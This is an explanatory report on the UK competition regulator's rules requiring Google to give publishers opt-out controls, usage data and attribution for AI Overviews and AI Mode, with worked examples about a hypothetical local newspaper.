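The two studies found falls of 5% and 38%, but they measured different things. The 38% applies only to searches with an Overview. If clicks were spread evenly across all searches, a 38% fall on the 42% with an Overview would be a fall of about 16% overall. The 5% fall in visits to Wikipedia is an average across readers worldwide, only about 40% of whom were in the United States. If the whole fall came from American readers, they made about 12 to 14% fewer visits. Both calculations are rough, partly because Google showed Overviews on a different share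 of searches in 2024, but they suggest that the studies broadly agree.

The Pew figures compared searches that may have differed in kind, a weakness that a third study partly addresses. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used one month of browsing data from a representative panel of 900 Americans, which may be the same data that Pew used. People who saw Overviews clicked less and more often ended their browsing there, even after the analysis adjusted for differences between individuals and for query features that make an Overview more likely. Simple factual questions are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap. The study is still weaker evidence than an experiment, since queries can differ in ways that nobody recorded.

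On these numbers, nosnippet was a poor defence against AI Overviews. Suppose Google Search would send the Gazette 1,000 clicks a week without Overviews. With Overviews, using the rough overall fall of 16%, it would send 840. If the Gazette then applied nosnippet to every page and the 45% figure from 2019 held, it would get about 460. Even if this made every Overview disappear, it would get only 550, and most Overviews would remain because Google could write them from other sites.

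The exact totals are unreliable because the inputs come from different countries and years. But the Gazette would suffer the nosnippet loss on every search in which it appears, and the Overview loss on only some of them. For most publishers, the setting would probably have caused a larger loss than the one it was meant to prevent.

### The dispute over click quality

Google's main reply, as the CMA reported it, is that people use AI answers as a starting point for further research, so the clicks that follow are more likely to lead to something valuable, such as a subscription. Google accepted that traffic might shift between sites, but said that sites adapting to users' new habits were receiving better visits.

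A rise in average click quality would not necessarily help a publisher. Suppose 100 people click through to the Gazette and two of them subscribe. If an AI Overview satisfies 38 people who only wanted the closing date, 62 visitors remain, and the same two subscribe. The subscription rate rises from 2% to about 3.2%, so the average click is "higher quality", but the Gazette gains no subscribers and loses the advertising revenue from 38 visits.

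The available evidence does not show even that improvement. In their ProMarket article, Agarwal and Sen reported no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or in the bounce rate, the share of visitors who leave almost at once. The lost clicks therefore seem to have been about as good as the remaining ones, because if Overviews had mainly removed casual visits, the remaining visitors should have stayed longer and bounced less. The experiment did not show whether people who click after reading an Overview are more likely to subscribe months later, which is closer to what Google means by value.

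Google has a stronger point when it says that a site's traffic can change for other reasons. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication, search traffic to the news site Business Insider fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews became standard in the United States only in May 2024, so they cannot explain the first two years of that fall. Changes in Google's ranking, competition from other sites and the use of chatbots could all have contributed.

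The effect also differs between sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that people posted more comments on the discussion site Reddit after Google introduced Overviews. Reddit is one of the sources that Overviews cite most, and it has a data-sharing agreement with Google. An Overview can therefore help a site that would otherwise appear far down the results, while taking readers from one that already ranks near the top.

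### What outsiders can check

The Wikipedia study is the easiest to check because it uses traffic data that Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, makes public. Other researchers can repeat the comparison or extend it to other languages.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) described the three groups in their browser experiment, reported in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, in a public registry entry dated 9 January 2026, two days after recruitment began. They planned for about 1,500 participants and ended up with 1,065. The smaller sample makes the estimates less precise, but outsiders can compare the results with the registered plan, which makes it harder to change the design afterwards to suit the results.

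Robots.txt files are public, so outsiders could also test the claim about Google-Extended by counting how many British websites block it and how many block GPTBot. The count would not show why the site owners made those choices.

Publishers can run small tests of nosnippet too. The Gazette could add it to half of its council reports for a month and compare the clicks. It could not run a similar test on AI Overviews, because in January 2026 Search Console combined clicks from AI features with all other clicks from Search. Google did not tell publishers how often their pages appeared in Overviews, and its terms of service forbid them from scraping the results (collecting them automatically with software) to find out.

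Google could therefore make a public claim about click quality that no publisher could test on its own traffic. The Publisher Requirement addresses this by making Google supply separate figures for AI features. The public still cannot compare the fall in Google's own experiment with the 38% fall that Agarwal and Sen found.

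## The opt-out from AI answers and AI training

In January 2026 the Gazette had no setting that would keep its articles out of AI Overviews without removing its snippets. The CMA's draft rule would have required Google to build one. The final rule of 3 June keeps that requirement and also requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from the training of the AI models inside Search. Most of the rule came into force on 3 December.

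### The draft, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of the CMA's January draft defined its terms, and paragraph 2 set out the main duty. Google would have to give publishers "effective controls" to withhold their Search Content from the grounding of search AI features, and from both the training and the grounding of broader AI services. Paragraph 3 added safeguards. Google would have to:

- adapt the controls as its AI products changed
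- refrain from downranking pages in ordinary results, or displaying them differently, because a publisher had opted out
- refrain from acquiring withheld content by another route.

The remaining paragraphs dealt with information for publishers and with source links.

The CMA also drafted Interpretative Notes explaining how it interprets the rule. In them, it expected Google to keep Google-Extended as the control for AI products outside Search and to build a new control for AI answers within Search. Google may comply in another way if it can show the CMA that its approach meets the rule.

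The table shows which uses of a page a publisher could refuse under the draft and under the final rule.

| Use of the page | Inside Google Search | Outside Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Training, including fine-tuning | Draft: no. Final: yes, through Google-Extended | Draft and final: yes, through Google-Extended |
| Grounding | Draft and final: yes, through a new control | Draft and final: yes, through Google-Extended |

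The gap in the draft was smaller than it appears in the table, because publishers could already use Google-Extended to opt out of training for the Gemini models that Google derives its Search models from. They lacked control only over the later fine-tuning of the Search models.

In June the CMA closed the gap by extending the main duty to all four combinations. It also rewrote the definitions so that "search generative AI features" and "broader generative AI services" each include the models that generate their responses. The draft covered AI services outside Search only if they offered "information retrieval capabilities", but the final version drops that condition. A Google writing assistant that never looks anything up could therefore fall within the rule if Google trained it on Search Content.

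### The dispute over fine-tuning

One of the two main reasons Google gave the CMA for leaving fine-tuning out of the rule was that it does publishers no realistic harm. Google said that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not which current facts to display, and that a model relying only on its training would often be out of date and prone to inventing things. By this reasoning, fine-tuning on the pool article might make a model slightly better at summarising council reports, but no resident would use the model instead of the Gazette to find the closing date.

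Google's other reason was that withholding pages from fine-tuning could lower a publisher's ranking in the ordinary listings. It said it used its fine-tuned models for several jobs in Search, including interpreting queries and ordering results, and these models might be less accurate on the withheld pages. Google also opposed covering only "generative" models and not "ranking" models. It argued that models change over time and can be used beyond their original purpose, so keeping the two kinds separate would probably require it to build and maintain duplicates.

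The CMA left fine-tuning out of the draft. It reasoned that the text in AI answers closely follows the pages Google has retrieved, so control over grounding would deal with the main problem.

Many respondents to the consultation disagreed, including the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group, Yelp and DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, according to the CMA's June decision. They argued that the gap would let Google get around an opt-out from grounding by relying more on fine-tuning. They also said that their content was valuable to Google for fine-tuning, so being unable to withhold it would weaken their bargaining position. And they doubted that Google was unable to separate its models. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group said the generative and ranking systems were already distinct and could stay that way without a major technical burden.

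The circumvention argument is weak for breaking news but stronger for material that changes slowly, such as recipes, explanations of tax rules or descriptions of long-established restaurants. A model could learn enough of this material in training to answer without retrieving the page.

In its consultation response, Google maintained that control over fine-tuning was unrelated to the CMA's concern about lost traffic. But in later discussions with the CMA, it confirmed that it could feasibly keep content that a site withholds through Google-Extended out of future fine-tuning of the models it uses exclusively to write answers in search AI features. It said it could not feasibly remove content those models had already been trained on. Google also told the CMA that it did not expect to need an additional control.

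The CMA then extended the rule to cover training inside Search and said in the notes that training includes fine-tuning. It expected the extra cost to be modest, partly because Google-Extended already handled choices about training. It did not expect a significant loss of quality, since Google has a very large index and can pay for content it needs. The final rule does not require Google to remove anything from existing models.

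Google's description of fine-tuning was probably right for news, but it did not address the point about bargaining. Content can be worth paying for even if a model trained on it never replaces a visit to the publisher's site. Google's confirmation also weakened its claim that separation was impractical.

The word "exclusively" in Google's confirmation leaves some doubt. The final rule applies to the models that generate responses in search AI features, even if they also do other things. If Google used one model both to rank pages and to write answers, the rule would seem to cover it, but the confirmation would not. Google had predicted that models would be used for new tasks. The CMA removed part of its reasoning on this point from the published decision, so outsiders cannot tell how many models already do both.

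### Control by folder and by page

In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to apply the new control for AI answers in Search to a directory of their website or to a single page. This would let a newspaper make different choices for different articles. Publishers could also easily withdraw a whole site by applying the control to its top directory, which contains everything else.

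The CMA saw several uses for letting publishers opt out individual pages. A publisher could opt out an article if a garbled summary would especially damage its reputation, or if most readers would be satisfied with a summary and not click through. It could also protect premium articles that it does not keep in a separate folder.

Google objected that page-level control would require it to crawl sites repeatedly, burdening itself and publishers, and would give users a fragmented and inconsistent experience. Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association, a trade body, replied that Google could use a tag in the page's code, much as it already does for other settings. The CMA found no evidence that the control would increase crawling. Google eventually confirmed that it could provide it but said it needed nine months, which the CMA allowed.

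In January this expectation appeared only in the draft notes. In June the CMA moved it into the rule itself, as paragraph 4, which makes it harder for Google to offer something else. Paragraph 4 also requires that publishers be able to use the control "effectively and efficiently". Some publishers had asked for more specific guarantees, such as a fast control that software can operate automatically. Google said such requirements would be disproportionate. In a footnote to the January paper, the CMA had suggested that Google might have to provide a way to quickly block a page from AI answers, for instance when an Overview misreports it. The final notes contain no such expectation, so a slow control might still comply.

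Google-Extended does not have to work page by page. The CMA thought that rebuilding it to do so would be more onerous and bring smaller benefits. If a publisher has to withdraw more pages than it would like, it loses less when they are missing from Gemini than when they are missing from AI answers in Search, which far more people see.

A new technical standard may make paragraph 4 outdated. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is discussing a common way for websites to state their preferences about AI. Google warned that its page control would be damaging if the industry adopted a different method. In response, the CMA promised to reconsider paragraph 4 if another standard emerges. On 30 October 2026, Google stated in its crawler documentation that it intends to support a shared, machine-readable signal for preferences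 about training. That signal alone would not determine how publishers refuse grounding.

### A scope that doesn't depend on product names

The CMA wanted to describe the services covered by what they do, because publishers could not tell which products Google-Extended covered. Under its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, published with the final rule, the controls apply to services that produce a substantial amount of AI-generated output in response to users' queries, where that output is grounded on Search Content or otherwise uses it.

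The controls would therefore apply from the start to a new Google travel assistant that answered questions from publishers' pages, whatever Google called it. The CMA also expects Google to extend the controls to new services while developing them. This timing matters because Google trains the model before it releases the product.

Google accepted this approach but objected to the draft notes' further expectation that it list the products each control covered. It said a list contradicted the idea of a description without product names. The CMA dropped the list, mainly so that Google would not have to update it after every minor change. Google must still explain each control's purpose, its main exceptions and the content it covers. The word "substantial" is open to dispute in borderline cases. For example, a map service that added one AI-written sentence to each restaurant's entry might fall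 outside the controls.

### The separate switches that the CMA refused

Several publishers wanted separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode. They pointed out that people use the two features differently. They also feared that a single opt-out could force a newspaper to accept AI Mode if it felt it had to appear in AI Overviews, which sit at the top of the ordinary results page. Many publishers also wanted separate choices about training, fine-tuning and grounding, partly so that they could sell permission for each.

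Google replied that Search is an integrated product and that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as a single experience, because people move between them while asking about the same thing. It also objected to separating training from grounding in its products outside Search. It argued that this would allow "free-riding", because publishers could take the traffic from grounded answers while refusing to contribute to the training that makes those answers possible.

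The CMA accepted that more switches inside Search could work but thought they might burden Google more and be too complicated for publishers to use well. It had seen no evidence that they were necessary. Outside Search, it was mainly concerned about Google using its position in search to compete in AI, and one combined switch addressed that concern.

In practice, publishers can separate AI answers from AI training to some extent, because the final rule relies on two independent controls. The Gazette can use the new control to leave AI Overviews and AI Mode but still allow training. It can also block Google-Extended, which stops future training both inside and outside Search, while still appearing in AI Overviews. This second option is close to the free-riding Google complained about, but it happens inside Search. The Gazette cannot supply Gemini's answers while refusing training, because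 Google-Extended controls both. It also cannot appear in AI Overviews without appearing in AI Mode.

The CMA's concern about complexity is reasonable for a plumber with a small website but less convincing for a national newspaper with full-time search staff. Google could have offered one simple switch by default and finer controls for those who wanted them. The bundling problem also remains, and would grow if AI Mode, where links are less prominent, took over more of Search.

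### Protection against retaliation

A publisher that opts out still depends on Google for much of its traffic. The January draft therefore prohibited Google from keeping or introducing ranking signals (the factors its systems use to order results) "whose purpose is to downrank" opted-out content. It also prohibited Google from displaying a page differently in ordinary results based on whether its publisher had opted out.

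Paragraph 9 of the CMA's final Notice replaces both prohibitions with a more general rule that Google must not try to stop publishers from using the controls or penalise them for doing so. Downranking is now only one example of prohibited conduct, so the clause might also cover a threat to withhold some other benefit from a publisher that opts out.

The rule's general limit to AI output shown to people in the UK also does not apply to paragraph 9. The CMA added it because publishers might fear that Google would downrank them in other countries if they opted out in the UK. For example, Google must not lower a Toronto newspaper in its Canadian search results to punish it for withholding articles from AI answers in the UK.

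The final version is weaker on how content is displayed. The draft notes covered any change in presentation that could reduce click-through rates. In the final notes, the CMA objects only to adverse changes whose purpose is to treat opted-out content differently. If Google redesigned its results page and opted-out sites ended up with smaller listings as a side effect, the draft would probably have prohibited this, but under the final version the CMA might have to show that Google intended it. The CMA does make clear in its notes that publishers should not lose features such as snippets by opting out, which is the main improvement over nosnippet.

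The CMA also accepts that Google may be unable to control every "second order" effect of an opt-out on ranking. It gives no examples, but if Google's systems learn from clicks, a site that no longer appears in AI Overviews might receive fewer visits and so provide less evidence that readers find it useful. Models fine-tuned without a site's pages might also assess those pages less accurately, as Google had warned.

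A ban on all such effects might be impossible to obey. But Google could use the exception to explain any fall in ranking, and a publisher would struggle to disprove the explanation. The Gazette could see from its own figures that it had dropped from second place to sixth, but not why. The CMA could investigate the cause more easily because it can demand Google's internal documents and compare what happened to many sites that opted out.

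### Getting the same content another way

Paragraph 5 of the final rule prohibits Google from trying to get round a publisher's opt-out by acquiring the withheld content from other sources. In the draft notes, the CMA's example was paying a third party to crawl an opted-out website. The final notes added the word "knowingly", so Google may have a defence if it buys a large collection without realising that it contains the Gazette's articles.

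The notes also contain an exception for open-source datasets, which anyone may download and use. The CMA considers it reasonable for Google to acquire withheld content through these datasets if their compilers obtained it legally.

Many publishers opposed the exception. They told the CMA that Google could use it to ignore their opt-outs, and that the legality of some datasets Google had used was disputed or unclear. Several asked the CMA to prohibit Google from using any opted-out content it found in these datasets. The CMA declined, saying that the rule concerns content that Google collects by crawling the web for Search and that open-source datasets are available to everyone.

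The exception fits the CMA's case for regulating Google. A small AI developer can download the same dataset, so Google's power in search gives it no advantage here. For a publisher, though, the source of the copy makes little difference, because an article that the Gazette withheld could still help to train Gemini. The exception matters less for grounding, since a dataset compiled months ago is little help in answering questions about this week's news.

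The legality condition may also be hard to apply. A dataset can contain text from millions of sites, collected under different countries' copyright laws, and the CMA has not explained how Google should check whether a dataset meets the condition. The exception for datasets appears only in the notes, not in the rule itself, so a court hearing a publisher's claim for damages might read paragraph 5 more strictly than the CMA does.

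### The setting Google released

On 3 June, the day the CMA imposed the rule, Google announced that it was testing a new control in Search Console. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, the control covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover. Google offered it first to some site owners in the UK and planned to extend it worldwide after testing.

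The setting is in the "Search generative AI" section of Search Console's settings page. According to Google's help page, the owner can include or exclude the site's links and content, which are included by default. *Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond the UK*, by the marketing agency Herdl, describes a third option, inheriting the choice made for a parent property. A "property" is a site, or part of one, that an owner has registered in Search Console.

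If an owner excludes a property, Google stops using its pages to ground AI answers and stops linking to them in those answers. The owner cannot keep the links while withholding the text. Google says it will not use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search.

*What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*, an August article in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, reported that Google began acting on site owners' choices on 17 June. Google generally takes a few days to process a change, and the content should then disappear from AI features within one or two days, though stored copies can delay this. The setting does not affect training. To opt out of training, owners still use Google-Extended, which by August also covered the training of models that write AI answers in Search.

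The setting applies to a whole Search Console property rather than to individual pages. Owners can register a folder as its own property, and a property can inherit a choice, so the setting appears to allow control by directory, which Google has had to offer since 3 December. Google does not have to offer control by page until 3 March 2027.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* reported that some site owners in the United States began to see the setting in July. A month later, Google was still offering it to only some owners. This was allowed at the time, but the final rule has no exception for a partial release.

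News publishers that opt out may lose placements in Top Stories as well as links in AI answers. Google normally shows Top Stories, a row of news articles, among the ordinary results, but the row now sometimes appears inside an AI Overview instead. NewzDash, which sells search tracking to news publishers, found this in 17.46% of the UK results it tracked that contained Top Stories, Search Engine Journal reported. NewzDash's founder, John Shehata, expects that publishers that opt out will probably lose these placements. Google had not confirmed this, and NewzDash did not publish its sample size.

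If Shehata is right, the anti-retaliation clause may offer little help, because its example of downranking concerns results outside search AI features. Google could make opted-out publishers less visible by moving more of the results page into an AI Overview. A publisher could argue that this frustrates the control, which the CMA tells Google not to do in its notes. The CMA has not yet ruled on this.

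### Withholding investigations but not the weather

Suppose the Gazette, a local newspaper, spends four months on an investigation and publishes the story in a website folder called "investigations". The paper also has a weather page, which it updates every morning from a public forecast.

The Gazette registers the investigations folder as a separate property in Search Console and excludes it from AI features, leaving the rest of the site included. It then adds an instruction for Google-Extended, covering the same folder, to its robots.txt file. This keeps the investigation out of Gemini's answers and future training.

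A resident in Thornbeck now searches for "pool roof survey". The Gazette's story appears in the ordinary results with its usual title and snippet. Google may still show an AI Overview but cannot base it on the Gazette's page. Nobody else has the story on the morning of publication, so the resident has to click to learn about the councillor's brother.

By the afternoon the BBC has reported the Gazette's findings on its own site. If the BBC has not opted out, Google can use its article to write an Overview that contains the main revelation. The opt-out therefore protects an exclusive story best in its first few hours, because the rule gives the Gazette control over its own pages but not over facts that others have since reported.

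The Gazette's weather page, however, carries the same forecast as dozens of other sites, so Google could write the Overview without it. If the paper withdrew the page, it would lose its chance of a link and probably gain no visits.

A week later, the sports desk publishes an investigation in the "sport" folder, which also holds match reports that the Gazette wants to keep in AI answers. To exclude only the investigation, the paper needs a control that applies to a single page. Until Google provides one, the Gazette can move the article to the investigations folder, or use nosnippet and accept a search listing without a text preview.

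### Evidence of uptake

By early December 2026, neither Google nor the CMA appeared to have published figures on how many sites had opted out. Google must include data on the use of each control in its compliance reports, and the CMA plans to examine how adoption differs between types of publisher. The evidence so far is mostly what publishers and their advisers have said.

*'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in July that new deals with Google prevented some publishers from opting out of AI indexing. The rule permits such deals. The CMA states in its notes that Google may negotiate agreements with publishers about their use of the controls and may promote the benefits of appearing in AI features. A low opt-out rate could therefore mean that publishers are content with AI Overviews, that Google is paying them to stay, or that they are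 afraid to leave.

Publishers also have a commercial reason to hesitate. If the Gazette withdraws a story that other papers also have, the Overview usually remains, and the Gazette loses any clicks from its link there. According to Search Engine Journal, Rahul Jain argued that opting out would hurt most publishers more than it helped. Jain heads Noble, which sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is plausible for news that many outlets cover.

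The opt-out would work better if many publishers used it at once, since Google would then have fewer pages to draw on for an Overview. But each publisher has to decide without knowing what its rivals will do, and the first to opt out may lose its place in the Overview to a competitor.

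## Usage data, explanations and source links

A publisher needs to know what it gets from appearing in Google's AI answers before it can decide whether to opt out. The Publisher Requirement therefore adds three duties to the opt-out. Google must give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in AI answers, explain how it uses that content and what its settings do, and credit its sources with links. All three came into force on 3 December 2026.

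Google must provide the usage data and source links only for AI answers inside Search. The CMA reasoned in January that competition from other assistants should push Google to give publishers decent data and credit in Gemini. It did not expect the same pressure in Search.

### What pooled figures hide

Publishers track their performance on Google with three numbers in Search Console. An impression is one appearance of a publisher's link on a results page, and a click is one visit through that link. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions.

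When the CMA opened its consultation, Search Console still combined these numbers for all of Search. Google had confirmed in June 2025 that AI Mode counted towards the same totals, according to *Google finally gives Search Console its own generative AI visibility reports*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land.

Suppose the Gazette compares two articles over a month: its report on the pool closure and a guide to growing vegetables on an allotment. The numbers are invented, and each appearance of a link counts separately.

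| Where the link appeared | Pool report | Allotment guide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 1,000 impressions, 100 clicks (10%) | 1,000 impressions, 50 clicks (5%) |
| AI answers | 1,000 impressions, 10 clicks (1%) | 1,000 impressions, 60 clicks (6%) |
| Pooled total | 2,000 impressions, 110 clicks (5.5%) | 2,000 impressions, 110 clicks (5.5%) |

If the Gazette sees only the bottom row, the two articles look identical. The rows above it show that people who see the pool report in an AI answer hardly ever click, perhaps because they only wanted the date, while the allotment guide gets more visits from AI answers than from ordinary results. Seeing those rows, the Gazette might withdraw the pool report and leave the allotment guide where it is.

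Even the separate rows don't show how many people would have clicked if Google had shown no AI answer, which is the figure the Gazette would most like to have. The European Publishers Council and Guardian Media Group asked for figures that would let publishers compare the effect of AI features on traffic with that of traditional search. The CMA did not add any, so a publisher still cannot make that comparison for its own site.

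### The figures Google must supply

The binding text on usage data barely changed between January and June. Google must give publishers "clear and detailed metrics on user engagement" with their content in search AI features. The CMA says in its final notes that these metrics should include impressions, clicks and click-through rate, with data on where in an answer Google credits the publisher. Google should report these metrics separately from the rest of Search, through a widely accessible tool such as Search Console.

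Most of the argument was about whether the usage data should go further and separate AI Overviews from AI Mode. Sixteen respondents, including the BBC, Skyscanner and Trainline, asked for separate figures, the most common request on usage data. Some said the two features send different amounts of traffic to other sites, and that publishers could adapt their content or commercial plans if they knew how each performed.

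Google objected that it keeps changing these features, so figures for each would soon go out of date. It also said that assigning clicks to one or the other would be misleading because people move between the two, and that separate figures would be volatile and obscure longer trends. The CMA removed Google's explanation of the volatility from the published decision.

In January the CMA said it was unclear what publishers could do with separate figures, and it kept to that position. In its August summary for website owners, it confirms that Google may combine the figures "across features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode". The decision is easier to defend because publishers cannot opt out of the two features separately. But separate figures might have helped publishers plan their coverage or negotiate. Google's point about volatility is also a weak reason to withhold them, since Google could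 have published a stable total alongside the less stable separate figures.

The CMA also turned down publishers' requests to know how often Google crawls their pages and for what purpose, and which kinds of query tend to trigger an AI answer that draws on their work. Publishers wanted the crawling data partly to check how their intellectual property was being used.

### Judging the quality of a click

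Google says that clicks from AI answers are worth more than other clicks. In January 2026 the CMA suggested two ways to let publishers check this. Google could give them a measure of click quality, or it could show them which visits came from an AI answer so that they could calculate click quality themselves.

Most respondents who commented liked the second idea. Several wanted more data, such as how deeply visitors engaged with a site, how many went on to buy something, or whether a visitor was a person or a machine. Google replied that most publishers could already judge quality by combining Search Console with their own website statistics, and that a new measure would force it to disclose its methods when its competitors did not have to.

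The CMA chose the label over the score because it thought publishers would trust their own measurements more than Google's, and that labelling would be less burdensome. Under the final notes, Google should provide a means by which publishers "can easily identify those clicks".

Google could do this by adding a short code to the web address when somebody clicks a link in an Overview. The Gazette's software would recognise the code and track what the reader did next. Say that 2 of 400 labelled visitors subscribe within a month, and 9 of 1,800 visitors from ordinary results. Both groups subscribe at a rate of 0.5%, so the AI clicks are no better. But with numbers this small, a single extra subscriber would lift the first rate to 0.75%. The Gazette would need many months of data to reach a firm conclusion, much longer than a national newspaper with more visitors.

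### What Google has released

Google launched its first separate reports on generative AI performance on 3 June, the day the CMA imposed the rule. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes one report on impressions in features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode, and another on AI features in Discover.

By the end of August, most site owners seemed to have access to Search Console's generative AI performance report, but it still lacked data on clicks and queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*. Google also hides the report from sites with too few impressions in AI features. A plumber whose site has one page on frozen pipes may therefore not see the report, although the rule makes no exception for small sites.

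From impressions alone, the Gazette would know that Google had shown its link 1,000 times, but not whether 10 or 60 people followed it. To meet the CMA's expectations, Google had to add clicks, click-through rates and labelled visits by 3 December. Its first compliance report is due by 3 January 2027. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires these reports to list every metric Google offers and explain how the metrics help publishers make informed decisions.

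### Explaining the use of content

Publishers can't tell from click figures how Google uses their pages. The January draft would have required Google to publish "clear and detailed information" on how it uses Search Content for training and grounding, and to make the effect and scope of its controls easy to understand.

Google worried that this could force it to reveal how its AI products work and put it at a disadvantage. In response, the CMA added a new term, Explanatory Information, to the final rule. This information must be clear, comprehensible and as user-friendly as possible, and it must help publishers decide whether to use the controls. It no longer has to be "detailed", although usage data still does. A page that a non-specialist can follow might therefore be enough, even if a publisher such as the Financial Times wanted more detail.

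Google has to describe the purpose and limits of each control, but it doesn't have to list products. The CMA dropped the list to spare Google constant updates. In January the CMA had also thought that Google should give examples of uses that fall inside and outside each control, but the final notes don't require them. That seems a loss, because examples need less upkeep than a complete list and would have helped publishers work out whether a new product was covered.

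Google should put the information somewhere accessible, publicise it, keep it up to date, and invite and act on feedback from publishers. The BBC and Guardian Media Group were among those who wanted Google to approach publishers directly, for instance by notifying them when a control changed. The final notes say only that Google should direct publishers to the information when they ask about the use of their content.

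Google may leave out commercial information if disclosing it "might significantly harm" its legitimate business interests. The CMA ruled out withholding information merely because it might lead publishers to opt out or because Google has kept it private until now. So Google could probably withhold exactly how it selects training text, but newspapers' objections would hardly justify concealing that it trains on news articles.

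Whenever Google leaves something out on these grounds, it must tell the CMA what it omitted and why, but it does not have to tell publishers. Someone at the Gazette who reads Google's explanation will therefore not know whether it is complete, and has to rely on the CMA to challenge an excessive omission.

### Accurate and visible links

Attribution means telling the reader where the material in an answer came from. If an Overview gives the right closing date for the Thornbeck pool but links to an old Gazette article about swimming lessons, the attribution is inaccurate because the article doesn't confirm the date. If the Overview links to the right article but puts the link behind a small icon that few people tap, the attribution is accurate but not prominent.

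Several publishers told the CMA that they lacked the information to monitor how Google credited them, and relied on staff and readers to notice mistakes. One said that credit appeared only sporadically. On design, one publisher wanted links within the text of the answer instead of an icon that opens a separate panel, and another wanted its logo and a headline link to be more prominent than the answer.

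Based mainly on what publishers had told it, the CMA accepted that people click less when a link is hard to notice. It acknowledged that Google had taken steps to improve attribution, but saw a risk that Google would have too little reason to continue because it faced little competition in search.

The CMA's January draft required Google to take reasonable steps to ensure that content was "sufficiently attributed". According to the draft notes, this meant accurate attribution and a clear way for users to reach any content that made a "significant contribution" to the answer. The CMA would also consider users' broader experience, the look of the page and the diversity of sources. It expected to consult Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, about how Google had balanced these factors.

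Nearly all respondents disliked some part of the proposed attribution duty. Many publishers thought "sufficient" attribution was too vague and asked for "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. Google thought the duty was unnecessary because it already had reason to credit its sources, and publishers could now opt out if it did so badly. It also said it could not easily tell which sources had contributed significantly, so to be safe it might have to show dozens of links, some irrelevant or unreliable, and publishers could get fewer clicks.

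Google's point about the test was valid. Suppose an Overview about the pool draws on the Gazette, the council's website and a regional paper that repeated the Gazette's story. All three pages give the closing date. The model receives text from all of them and writes one sentence, with no record of how much each page contributed and nothing to show that the Gazette did the original reporting.

Google's argument about incentives is less persuasive. A publisher unhappy with its links can threaten to leave, but the threat is weak if leaving would hurt the publisher more than staying. The CMA agreed that the opt-out would help but thought it would not be enough by itself.

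In June the CMA dropped "sufficiently" and "significant contribution" from its draft rule. The final rule requires Google to take reasonable steps to ensure that publishers' content in search AI features is "attributed clearly, accurately", and that users have "a clear means to access" it. The duty is wider than the draft in one respect, because it has no threshold for how much a page must contribute. But the CMA also moved user experience, "design aesthetics" and source diversity from the notes into the rule, which makes it easier for Google to defend a discreet link.

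The final rule and notes also omit the word "prominent". In the draft notes, the CMA expected Google to explain how it made sources prominent enough for users to find. The CMA deleted that passage, saying the rule now made the point clear, but a publisher with a barely visible link would have to argue that the link was not "clear". The CMA said it wanted to avoid prescribing a design. That is understandable when Google changes its results page so often, but it leaves publishers without the minimum standard they had asked for.

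Google must also publish Explanatory Information on how it chooses which content to credit, how it monitors accuracy and how publishers can identify mistakes. In August the CMA worded the last item slightly more strongly, as how publishers "can flag inaccurate or missing attribution".

### Reporting on factual accuracy

An AI answer can be wrong even when it credits its sources properly, and publishers care because readers may blame the newspaper named beside the mistake. The January draft would have made Google explain how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of its AI answers, and the CMA expected the explanation to include figures.

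Google argued that publishers could do nothing useful with such figures, that they would reveal sensitive information to rivals, and that bad actors might use them to game its systems. The CMA removed the expectation. It accepted that AI answers can never be completely accurate because a model generates them by probability. It also thought that a figure from Google would mean little without comparable figures from other services, and might put Google at a disadvantage. It had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than those of similar services.

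That last reason is weaker than it sounds. Services are hard to compare partly because outsiders lack the figures the CMA had proposed to ask for. The CMA had seen internal Google documents from July 2024 on factual accuracy, but it removed the results from the published paper. Publishers could also have learned from Google's figures without comparing it with other services, for example whether its answers about local news were getting better or worse, or were less reliable than its answers about sport.

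Google must still explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure accuracy, and how it deals with errors. It has told the CMA that one of its methods is to have human raters review sample Overviews and judge how well each one reflects the pages behind it. This tests whether an Overview is faithful to its sources, so it would not catch an error repeated from them, such as a closing date that the Gazette had misprinted as 13 March.

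### Why there is no dedicated complaints process

Publishers that found mistakes wanted someone at Google to correct them. Iconic Media, a local news publisher, asked for a quick way to report misleading uses of its content and a fast process for correcting them. It also wanted alerts showing how often its work appeared in AI answers, because it could not check this by hand at scale.

Google pointed to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each AI answer. Anyone who presses thumbs-down can select "Not factually correct". Google receives hundreds of thousands of these responses worldwide each day, and the CMA understood that Google considers them in aggregate. The CMA recognised that this arrangement is limited because publishers get no reply and cannot see the data Google collects.

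The CMA refused to require a dedicated process for complaints about attribution. Complaints could come from a material fraction of the sites in Google's index, which the CMA put at several billion, and Google would have to read, prioritise and act on them. Individual errors are hard to investigate because the same query can produce a different answer a minute later, and Google cannot directly correct a sentence in a model's output. The CMA preferred to rely on the attribution duty, the existing buttons and a publisher's ability to withdraw the affected page.

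In January the CMA had suggested a more modest measure, which would have let publishers withdrawing a page through Search Console tick a box giving the reason, such as a factual error. Only a site's owner can use Search Console for that site, so Google could have distinguished publishers' reports from anonymous feedback. Google would not have had to answer each report, which would have avoided most of the cost that worried the CMA. Several respondents supported the idea, but it does not appear in the final notes.

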